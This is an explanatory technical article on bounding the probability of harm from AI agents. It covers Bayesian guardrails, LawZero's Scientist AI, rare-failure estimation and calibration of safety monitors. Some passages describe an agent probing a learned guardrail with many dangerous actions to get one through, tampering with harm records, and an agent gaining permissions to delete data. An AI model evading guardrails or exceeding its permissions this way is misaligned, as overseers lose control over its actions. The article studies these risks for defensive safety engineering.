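The bandit's 1,024 theories included the true one by construction, but outside a simulation the true theory may be missing from the set. Suppose a guardrail considers only two theories, under which an action causes harm 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, and the true rate is 50 percent. Each harmful outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the 90 percent theory by nine, and each harmless one divides them by nine. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other, as a biased-coin example in the appendix to Bengio and colleagues' paper shows. Whenever the odds favour the 10 percent theory by more than nine to one, the rule for independent data returns a bound of 10 percent, far below the true risk of 50 percent.

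An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the guarantee is circular because it assumes that the set of theories contains a correct one. To check this, engineers would have to verify that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem they hoped the bound would solve. The critique also claims that the method has no fallback when the theories are only approximately correct. This is slightly too strong, because with independent data the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But closeness is measured by fit to the data as a whole, and a theory can fit 10,000 safe trips very well while being wrong about collisions. The critique seems right about open-ended settings, but for a machine with a short, well-studied list of possible faults, engineers could have good independent reasons to think the set is complete.

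One way to make it more plausible that the set contains a correct model is to make the set very large. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) still require a correct model in the set, but they defend the requirement by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code. These should be able to express every known scientific model. However, the credible-set bound becomes much harder to use with such a large set, because their prior favours short descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of about $10^{-30}$, and $\alpha$ has to be smaller still. The credible set may then include many strange theories under which a harmless action would be dangerous.

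The critique also notes that the proof for independent data fails if there are uncountably many theories, as when they have continuous parameters. This matters less in practice, because a computer stores parameters with finite precision, so it can represent only finitely many theories.

### Cost, caution and agents that look for errors

Nobody can calculate an exact posterior over all programs or all neural networks. Bengio and colleagues propose amortised inference, which trains a network to estimate posterior probabilities so that each query is fast at run time. Bengio adds in a blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, that such estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, even if the amount of data stays fixed. More computing power, which usually makes AI systems more dangerous, would then improve safety. But the guardrail also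 has to search for the most cautious plausible theory before each action, and Bengio and colleagues concede in their paper that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

More computation would not fix excessive caution, since in the bandit experiment the credible set with $\alpha$ near 0 rejected almost every action even with exact posteriors. Some simple theories can predict harm from a harmless action and still remain consistent with any amount of data. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to give the system evidence against such theories, but they don't test this.

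An agent may also find actions whose risk the estimator underestimates. Suppose a learned guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous action in 1,000. If the errors are independent, an agent that proposes 1,000 different dangerous actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learns from rejections could do better. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. One partial answer is a more capable guardrail, and according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio considers it important that a guardrail be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A smarter guardrail would probably make fewer errors that an agent can exploit, but the proofs don't cover any estimation error, however small.

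The credible set offers some protection against tampering with harm records. While the recording works, harm and recorded harm can't be told apart in the data. With a small enough $\alpha$, the theory that $H$ marks harm and the theory that it marks recorded harm therefore both stay in the set, and the guardrail uses whichever gives the higher risk. If tampering counts as harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can reject a first attempt at it. This protection may end once the recording fails.

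### From Guaranteed Safe AI to Scientist AI

The bound is one attempt to work out the details of "guaranteed safe AI", a programme for designing AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees that David Dalrymple and colleagues, Bengio among them, proposed in 2024. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a design needs a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions or policies against the specification. In the Bayesian version, the theories and their posteriors form the world model, the event $H$ is the specification, and the comparison of the bound with the limit is the verifier. The verifier checks each action at run time because nobody could test every possible situation in advance. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can carry out the programme.

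LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is trying to build a related system called Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and an estimator that assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it judges the generator's arguments, which may be misleading.

Two features of training should keep the estimator neutral. Contextualisation attributes each claim to its source, so "the aisle is clear" becomes "an operator wrote that the aisle was clear", and the estimator has to infer whether the operator was right. Consequence invariance means that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so the estimator has no direct incentive to make predictions that steer people towards particular outcomes.

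The formal safety case by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, which LawZero released in July 2026, bounds a different probability from the 2024 paper. It concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose use behind a guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their training loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in any group, and training could raise that share a hundredfold, the bound would be 1 in 10,000.

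The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which random errors are unlikely to produce. It also argues that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training contains no signal about consequences, though the theorem assumes a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$ rather than deriving one. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the resulting chance as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but this depends on $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$, which the paper argues are small but does not measure.

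The safety case also leaves the ramp problem unsolved. Its guardrail blocks an answer if the predicted odds of harm from giving it exceed the odds from withholding it by too much. The predictor approximates a posterior average, so an exact version would put the risk on the ramp at 7.7 percent, whereas the credible set can return 90 percent. Operators could add a margin for approximation error, but this might not protect them if the ramp was oily. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by the true theory. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say it does not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and they exclude honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power.

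Neither LawZero publication reports a test of a working guardrail. The safety case states what contextualisation has to achieve but gives no completed algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. An experimental study listed on LawZero's research page tests whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activations, not whether a guardrail can block harmful actions. Governments have pledged money for larger experiments. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports pledges to the project of 150 million Canadian dollars from Canada and 100 million euros from Germany.

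## Estimating the probability of harm over a whole plan

The guardrails that Bengio and colleagues tested limit the risk of one action at a time. The warehouse's 1 percent limit applies to a whole trip, so the planner needs the probability of a collision on at least one of the 20 steps.

### Combining the risks of single steps

If every step has the same probability of harm $p$ and the steps are independent, the plan is safe with probability $(1-p)^T$, and the probability of harm within $T$ steps is

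$$P=1-(1-p)^T.$$

If each action independently carries a 10 percent risk of harm, a plan of 25 actions has about a 93 percent chance of causing harm at least once. To keep the total risk of a 20-step plan below 1 percent, each step can carry a risk of only about 0.05 percent.

Real steps are rarely independent, because a packer who is in the aisle now will probably still be there a second later. If $p_t$ is the probability of harm at step $t$, the following holds for any kind of dependence:

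$$\max_t p_t\;\le\;P\;\le\;\sum_t p_t.$$

The sum of the step risks is an upper bound on the risk of the whole plan, called the union bound. The sum counts each harmful future once for every step on which it is harmful, so it can overstate the plan's risk but never understate it. Suppose ten steps of a route each have a risk of 0.5 percent and the others have none. The route's risk is 0.5 percent if the same futures are harmful on all ten steps, and 5 percent if each step is harmful in different futures. A planner that compared only the highest step risk with a 1 percent limit would accept the route in both cases.

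Some planners apply the union bound by dividing the total risk limit among the steps. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) warns that overestimating risk in this way can rule out every plan and leave the robot frozen. The overestimate also grows with the number of checks. Suppose the robot spends the last five seconds pressed against someone's leg in 1 percent of futures. With one check per second, the step risks add up to 5 percent, and the independence formula gives 4.9 percent. With ten checks per second, the sum is 50 percent and the formula gives 39 percent, though the true risk is still 1 percent.

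Either formula can underestimate the risk, because a robot can also hit something between two checks, as *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) points out. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) found in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* that such approximations can be wrong by many multiples even in simple examples.

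Apart from harm between checks, the exact formula uses the conditional risk $h_t$, the probability of harm at step $t$ given that none has happened before:

$$P=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

In the leg example, $h_t$ is 1 percent when contact begins and zero afterwards, so the formula gives 1 percent however often the model checks. A hazard predictor that supplies $h_t$ therefore has to learn from the first moment of harm, not from every second of contact.

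### Three estimators

The simplest estimator runs the world model forward $N$ times under the plan and calculates the share of rollouts that contain the harmful event. Each rollout simulates the whole plan, so the estimate accounts for dependence between steps without a separate formula. The estimate's standard error is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$. For the long route, with a risk of 0.5 percent, 1,000 rollouts would contain five collisions on average, and the standard error would be 0.22 percentage points.

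A hazard predictor can make the estimate more precise. Instead of scoring each rollout 0 or 1, the planner adds up the predicted hazards $h_t$ along it until the first harm or the end of the plan. The average is the same, but rollouts without a collision now contribute too. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often a language model produces a given token (a word or part of a word), adding up the token's probability at each position until it appeared. The standard error was below 1.5 percent of the estimate even for the rarest events they report, with probabilities down to about one in a billion.

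Another estimator is a value function for eventual harm. Let $V_k(z)$ be the probability of harm within the next $k$ steps from latent state $z$ if the agent keeps to a fixed policy. It satisfies

$$V_k(z)=h(z,a)+\big(1-h(z,a)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{k-1}(z')\big],\qquad V_0=0,$$

where $a$ is the policy's action and $z'$ is the next latent state if no harm occurs. Harm either happens now or, if it doesn't, may happen in the remaining $k-1$ steps. Training moves a network's estimate for one state towards the right-hand side, which it computes from the network's own estimate for the next state. Afterwards, a single evaluation replaces thousands of rollouts. However, the values apply only to the policy used in training. Some safety filters for robots use a similar recursion for the worst case instead of the probability.

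For text, this quantity is the probability that a partly written response will end in the harmful event, which *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) calls the prefix value function. Yang and colleagues explain why it is hard to obtain. An exact calculation has to sum over every continuation, and GPT-2, a small language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can produce about $10^{47}$ different ten-token outputs. The function is also hard to learn from examples because an event with probability $\mu$ appears only once in about $1/\mu$ ordinary outputs.

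The remaining option is to train a network to predict directly whether harm will occur within the 20-step horizon. Its inputs are the current latent state and the whole action sequence. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) took this approach to predicting states. Its model outputs the result of a whole action sequence at once, and led to better choices of action than a one-step model.

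Direct prediction skips the intermediate steps of a plan. *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a model which jumps to a fixed horizon provides no intermediate rewards. Likewise, a direct hazard predictor doesn't show where on the route the collision would happen, so the planner can't tell which step to change. The predictor also has to be retrained for a different horizon, and it has to handle many more possible inputs than a one-step model. If the robot can choose among five moves each second, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 moves, and a log of 10,000 trips contains almost none of them.

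### How one-step errors grow

In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors carry forward. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in a single step, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step of the model can magnify a difference between two latent states. The error after $k+1$ steps is at most the old error, magnified by $L$, plus a new one-step error:

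$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_K\le\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{K-1}).$$

Suppose the latent state is simply a packer's position, and the model is wrong by at most 1 centimetre per step:

| Magnification per step, $L$ | Largest error after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 cm | 7 cm | 9 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.1 | 6 cm | 16 cm | 57 cm |
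| 1.2 | 7 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm |

These are upper limits, and in practice some errors cancel. But an error of half a metre can change whether an imagined robot passes a packer or hits them. Counting more rollouts doesn't correct such errors, because all the rollouts come from the same model.

The value function needs no rollouts at run time, but its training also computes each step's estimate from the next step's estimate. If every update underestimates the risk by 0.05 percentage points, the errors add up to about 1 percentage point over 20 steps, which is the warehouse's entire limit. Direct prediction avoids both problems if its labels come from real trips. Its errors instead occur on plans that differ from those in the log.

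*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many practical methods keep rollouts short for this reason. A value function can then estimate what follows the last imagined step, as Dreamer's second network does for reward. *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* instead keeps a one-step model but trains it on its errors several steps ahead. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem. One remedy is to return regularly to observed evidence, as model-predictive control does by replanning after each action. The new observation corrects the next forecast, but by then the robot may already have entered the wrong aisle.

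### When harm is rare

Even with a perfect model, counting becomes expensive when harm is rare. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, give the standard error of the count relative to the true probability:

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{P}=\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}}.$$

Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10 percent takes about a million rollouts ($N$). Only about 100 of them would contain the harm, and the precision depends almost entirely on those 100. If the harm were ten times rarer, the same relative error would take ten times as many rollouts.

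Importance sampling reduces this cost by making harm more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of a future $x$ under the model, and let $\mathbf 1[x\in F]$ be 1 if $x$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. For any other density $q$, called the proposal, that is positive wherever a harmful future is possible,

$$P=\int\mathbf 1[x\in F]\,p(x)\,dx=\int\mathbf 1[x\in F]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

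The last expression is an average over futures drawn from $q$. The estimator therefore draws $N$ futures from $q$ and gives each harmful one the weight $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$ in place of a full count:

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbf 1[x_i\in F]\,w(x_i).$$

If the proposal makes a particular harmful future 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts for one thousandth.

As an example, take the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is about 3.2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling needs about 3.2 million draws for a relative error of 10 percent. If we sample from a normal distribution centred at 4 instead, half of the draws exceed 4. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

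$$w(x)=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}}=e^{8-4x}.$$

A draw of 3.7 counts as zero, a draw of 4.1 counts as 0.00022, and a draw of 5 counts as 0.000006. The average of the squared weighted values is $e^{16}$ times the probability that a standard normal exceeds 8, or about $5.5\times10^{-9}$. Dividing this by $P^2$ and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.5 per draw. A relative error of 10 percent therefore takes about 450 draws, 7,000 times fewer than before.

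### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

If values below −4 are also harmful, for example because a vehicle can leave the road on either side, the true probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. The proposal centred at 4 would produce a value below −4 about six times in $10^{16}$ draws, so in practice it never does. The estimate stays near 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, and varies little between runs.

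In theory the estimator is still unbiased, because a draw of −4 would receive a weight of about 26 billion and make up for all the missing ones. In practice, such a draw will almost never occur. The spread of the observed weights doesn't reveal the problem, because it reflects only the failures that were sampled.

One precaution is to draw some of the samples from the original distribution. If it supplies a share $1-\alpha$ of the draws, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence, although the mixture doesn't locate the missing failures. In a test with a simulated drone, the learned failure region left out some failures. With a million simulations, the bound was 1.38 percent,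 while ordinary sampling gave a bound of 1.43 percent. The true rate was about 1.37 percent. The bound was valid, but importance sampling tightened it very little at this failure rate.

### A method for autonomous systems

A proposal for a vehicle has to cover a long sequence of disturbances, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's changes of speed. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a network that looks at the current state $s_t$ and proposes a distribution $q(x_t\mid s_t)$ for the next disturbance $x_t$. If $d(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the distribution expected in normal operation, the weight of a simulated run is

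$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The best proposal would generate failures in their natural proportions. To approach it, the method simulates a batch of runs with the current network and accepts or rejects each one so that the retained set gradually resembles natural failures more closely. It then trains the network on that set and repeats. Because early batches contain few failures, the method gives partial credit to near misses.

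Delecki and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling and with the cross-entropy method, an older way of fitting a proposal. In this comparison, the cross-entropy method used one distribution for all states. The table gives the average size of the error as a share of the true failure probability, over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each.

| Simulated system | Failures per 100,000 runs | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy method | New method |
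|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum under random pushes | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 fighter avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall left or right, and the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were 54 percent too low on average and varied little between trials, as in the example with two tails.

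The "true" probabilities come from 10 million ordinary simulations. For the pendulum, these produced only about 200 failures, so the "true" probability is itself uncertain by around 7 percent. An error of 6 percent is therefore about the smallest the test could detect. All the results depend on the assumed distribution of disturbances.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two related methods found failures in the simulation of a commercial self-driving truck where ordinary sampling found none. Finding failures helps engineers fix them, but it doesn't by itself show how often they occur.

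### Rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses each token at random from a predicted distribution, so even a harmless prompt may occasionally lead to a destructive command. Yang and colleagues estimate how often this happens for a fixed prompt. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, uses a copy of the language model as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. Training adjusts the copy's parameters to make such commands more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty increases if the observed importance weights vary too much.

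The event gives almost no training signal at first because it hardly ever occurs, so the method needs a substitute score that it can always compute. For the event "this token appears somewhere in the output", the score is the token's log probability averaged over all positions. For an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the delete command alone. This score would also favour harmless failed attempts, which wastes samples, but that is a smaller problem than ignoring some of the ways the event can happen.

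The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 and on Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the proposal took another 38,400 outputs. Even including that training, the method used roughly 950 times less computation than ordinary sampling.

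More complicated events were harder to estimate. When three given words all had to appear in any order, the method reduced computation by at most 11-fold. For the most common of these events, which had a probability of 0.7 percent, the method took about 150 times as much computation as ordinary sampling because of the training it required.

A factor of ten is also a loose standard, because an estimate of 1 in 10 million would count as accurate even if the true probability were 1 in a million. For a system with millions of users, that difference could make the risk unacceptable. Yang and colleagues chose events based on words because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. They have not shown that the method works for an agent that deletes a database, where it would be much harder to notice that the estimate had missed a kind of failure.

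Liu and colleagues generate many responses with the original model instead of training a proposal. They pause at intervals to group the unfinished responses by the model's internal activations. They then copy responses in sparsely filled groups and drop some in crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it imprecise. Researchers can reuse the same responses for a new definition of harm, whereas a proposal trained for one kind of harm may rarely produce another.

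### Failures in the model and failures in the world

These methods measure how often harm occurs inside a model. If the warehouse model wrongly predicts that a loaded robot brakes as quickly as an empty one, a million rollouts will give a precise but wrong estimate of the collision probability. Importance sampling may make this worse because it concentrates on rare situations, where the world model has had the least training data. Some of the collisions it finds may be model errors, and it may miss real ones. The language-model methods have an advantage because they sample the actual system rather than a model of it. But they only measure the probability of an output, such as a delete command, and whether that command does any harm depends on the computer that runs it.

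Tests in the real world don't have this problem, but they need many runs. Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trips without a collision. If its true collision rate per trip is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

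The rule of three states that if a robot completes $n$ trips without a collision, the 95 percent upper bound on its collision rate is about $3/n$ per trip. After 300 such trips, a warehouse operator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trips without a collision. A single collision raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The calculation assumes that the log records every collision and that the test conditions match those of later use. Strictly, the count starts again whenever engineers change the robot's software.

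Small trials therefore reveal little about rare failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a simulated failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for the four-legged Go2 robot. If the physical robot failed at the same rate, 50 trials would have a 98 percent chance of showing no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 6 percent, more than 150 times the true rate.

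## Calibrating the predicted probabilities

A planner that applies a 1 percent limit to collision risk relies on the prediction for each route, but counting collisions over many trips tests only the robot's overall failure rate. If the hazard predictor is calibrated, about 4 percent of the routes it rates at 4 percent should end in a collision. Engineers can check calibration on logged trips that they kept out of training.

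### Checking predictions against outcomes

A reliability table groups held-out cases by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each group with what happened. This invented one covers 10,000 warehouse trips with 20 collisions:

| Predicted risk | Trips | Average prediction | Collisions expected | Collisions observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | 9,500 | 0.08% | 7.6 | 8 | 0.08% |
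| 0.2% to 1% | 200 | 0.8% | 1.6 | 8 | 4% |
| Above 1% | 300 | 1.5% | 4.5 | 4 | 1.3% |

The model's predictions are accurate for most trips but badly wrong for the middle group. It puts the collision risk of those routes just under the warehouse's limit, but 4 percent of them ended in a collision. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because a true rate of 0.8 percent would produce eight or more collisions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such samples.

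The most common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between prediction and observed rate, weighted by the number of cases $n_j$ in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\,\big|\bar y_j-\bar p_j\big|.$$

The average error here looks excellent, at 0.07 percentage points, because the dangerous group, with an error of 3.2 points, holds only 2 percent of the trips. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) describes the same problem in medical data, where the common outcome dominates the measure. The choice of groups can hide even more error. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) uses ten groups of equal width, which is a common choice. This would put every prediction below 10 percent in one group and let overestimates cancel underestimates.

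A model can also achieve a perfect ECE without distinguishing safe routes from dangerous ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 60 percent of cases belong to one class. A model that assigns that class a 60 percent probability in every case counts as perfectly calibrated. In the warehouse, the equivalent model would predict 0.2 percent for every trip.

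The Brier score and the log score avoid this by scoring each prediction $p_i$ against its own outcome $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{Log}=-\frac1n\sum_i\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

Lower is better for both, and both are lowest on average when the model reports the true probability. The log score is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss used in training. If every trip in the reliability table received its group's average prediction, the three measures would compare as follows:

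| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the table | 0.0007 | 0.001983 | 0.0126 |
| 0.2% for every trip | 0 | 0.001996 | 0.0144 |
| 0% for every trip | 0.0020 | 0.002000 | Infinite |

The Brier score ranks the forecasts correctly but barely separates them, because a squared error can't exceed 1 even when a forecast is confidently wrong. The log score separates them clearly, but one mislabelled trip with a tiny predicted risk can dominate the result. For a planner with a 1 percent limit, the most useful check is the table, with narrow ranges of predicted risk around the limit and the number of collisions in each.

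### Correcting a model after training

Recalibration adjusts the trained network's output without changing the network itself. The correction must be fitted to held-out data, because a network usually fits the collisions it trained on better than new ones. In the table below, $s$ is the network's score before the logistic function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability.

| Method | Corrected probability | What engineers fit |
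|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(s/T)$ | One number, which makes all predictions more or less extreme |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(as+b)$ | A slope and a shift |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never falls as $s$ rises | The height and position of each step |

As shown earlier, training with a weight of 10 on harmful steps turns true risks of 0.5 and 4 percent into predictions of 4.8 and 29 percent. Suppose two groups of held-out trips show this pattern. On the score scale, the predictions are −2.99 and −0.88, and the observed rates are −5.29 and −3.18. Platt scaling therefore finds a slope of 1 and a shift of −2.30, which is minus the logarithm of 10. This removes the effect of the weight exactly, even if nobody recorded the weight.

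Temperature scaling can't do this, because it never changes a prediction of 50 percent. A temperature of 0.565 would correct the first group's prediction to 0.5 percent, but it would put the second group's at 17.5 percent, more than four times the true rate.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular shape for the error, so it can correct more irregular patterns. In the reliability table, the observed rate falls from 4 percent in the middle group to 1.3 percent in the top one. Because its fitted curve can't decrease, isotonic regression merges the two groups and assigns both their combined rate of 12 collisions in 500 trips, or 2.4 percent. The robot then correctly avoids the dangerous routes, but the correction can't restore the lost distinction between the groups.

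Isotonic regression can also dangerously underestimate risk when harm is rare. If the 3,000 lowest-scoring trips contain no collision, it assigns them a risk of exactly zero, although by the rule of three their true collision rate could be as high as 0.1 percent.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for generating artificial examples of a rare class, cites simulations that compared models trained with and without a correction for class imbalance. The uncorrected models had equal or better calibration in every scenario, and recalibration could not always fix the corrected models. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's collection reported a measure of calibration. Leaving the data unbalanced doesn't ensure good calibration either, since *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that calibration gets worse as the rare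 class gets rarer.

### A threshold from trajectories that ended in harm

A filter that only accepts or blocks plans needs a threshold. Conformal prediction can set one even if the predicted risks are badly calibrated, because it uses only their order. Suppose engineers have $n$ held-out trajectories that ended in harm. They sort the risks that the model predicted for these plans beforehand from lowest to highest. The filter blocks any plan whose predicted risk is at least $r_{(k)}$, the $k$-th lowest.

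If a new harmful trajectory is exchangeable with the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the lowest $k$ places:

$$P(\text{miss})=P\big(r_{n+1}<r_{(k)}\big)\le\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The most cautious choice is $k=1$, which sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful trajectory. To keep the miss rate at 5 percent or less, $1/(n+1)$ must be at most 0.05, which requires at least 19 harmful trajectories. The warehouse has 20 collisions, which is just enough if none are used for training. Feldman and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour score, which let them use all 25 of their failures both to recognise danger and to set the threshold. To calibrate a random forest for comparison, they had to reserve 10 failures, so the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 9 percent.

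The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 trajectories that the engineers might have collected, so the threshold from a particular set can miss more than 5 percent of future harm. If the trajectories are independent, the probability of this is $0.95^{19}$, or 38 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 5 percent, the engineers would need 59 harmful trajectories, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

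Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) defend the weaker guarantee in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* on the grounds that dangerous examples are so hard to obtain. They applied it to driver warnings and to a robot that grasps objects, and report false-alarm rates below 1 percent in many set-ups. They also point out that missed warnings may occur together. This hardly matters to a driver who will have at most one collision, but a company with a large fleet could suffer many failures at once. In tests on two real driving datasets, the failures were not highly correlated.

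### What a 5 percent miss rate leaves open

A miss rate describes harmful plans only. Suppose 2 percent of proposed plans are harmful, and the filter misses 5 percent of those and blocks 20 percent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 plans:

| | Accepted | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Safe plans | 7,840 | 1,960 | 9,800 |
| Total | 7,850 | 2,150 | 10,000 |

Only 10 of the 7,850 accepted plans were harmful, or 0.13 percent, which is much lower than readers might expect from the 5 percent. But 91 percent of the blocked plans were safe, so operators may start to ignore the filter or switch it off. The conformal guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a filter that blocked every plan would satisfy it.

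The probability that an accepted plan is harmful also depends on the share of harmful plans reaching the filter. If a busy season raises that share from 2 to 10 percent, the filter accepts 50 harmful plans and 7,200 safe ones. The probability is then 0.69 percent, about five times as high as before, even though the miss rate is unchanged.

Many robot monitors are calibrated on successful runs because failures are scarce, so their guarantee limits false alarms rather than missed failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, calibrated their monitor on 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. It detected 72 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 16 percent of successes with one type of threshold, and 91 and 35 percent with a more sensitive type. Both thresholds nominally allowed false alarms on at most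 10 percent of successes, but the tests included unfamiliar situations that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Even on normal data, the false-alarm rate can be far from the stated level. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) used an approximate conformal threshold that should have flagged 5 percent of normal behaviour at one setting and 99 percent at another. It flagged 0.2 to 3 percent of normal steps at the lower setting and 10 to 15 percent at the higher one. The threshold applies to whole episodes, so counting steps does not test it exactly, but a user could not infer the false-alarm rate from the setting.

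### Calibrated safety forecasts from camera images

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) tested calibration on world models that predict safety from images. The test systems were a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track, a simulated cart that had to keep its pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical "donkey car" that had to stay in the right-hand lane. From the most recent images and actions, each model estimated the probability that the system would be safe $k$ frames later. The estimate covers only that frame, so a car that left the track and returned before then would count as safe.

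One family of predictors estimated safety directly from the images. The other used a world model to forecast future images or latent states, which a separate evaluator then judged. Mao and colleagues balanced the training data so that it had equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, which distorts the probabilities. They then tried seven recalibration methods on held-out data and kept whichever gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Isotonic regression was best for the racing car, and a related method was best for the other two systems.

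The table shows a direct network and the strongest world model on the longest horizons. The missed-danger column covers yes-or-no predictions before any recalibration.

| System and horizon | Predictor | Unsafe cases predicted safe | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 frames | Direct | 54% | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Racing car, 180 frames | World model | 36% | 0.052 | 0.0002 |
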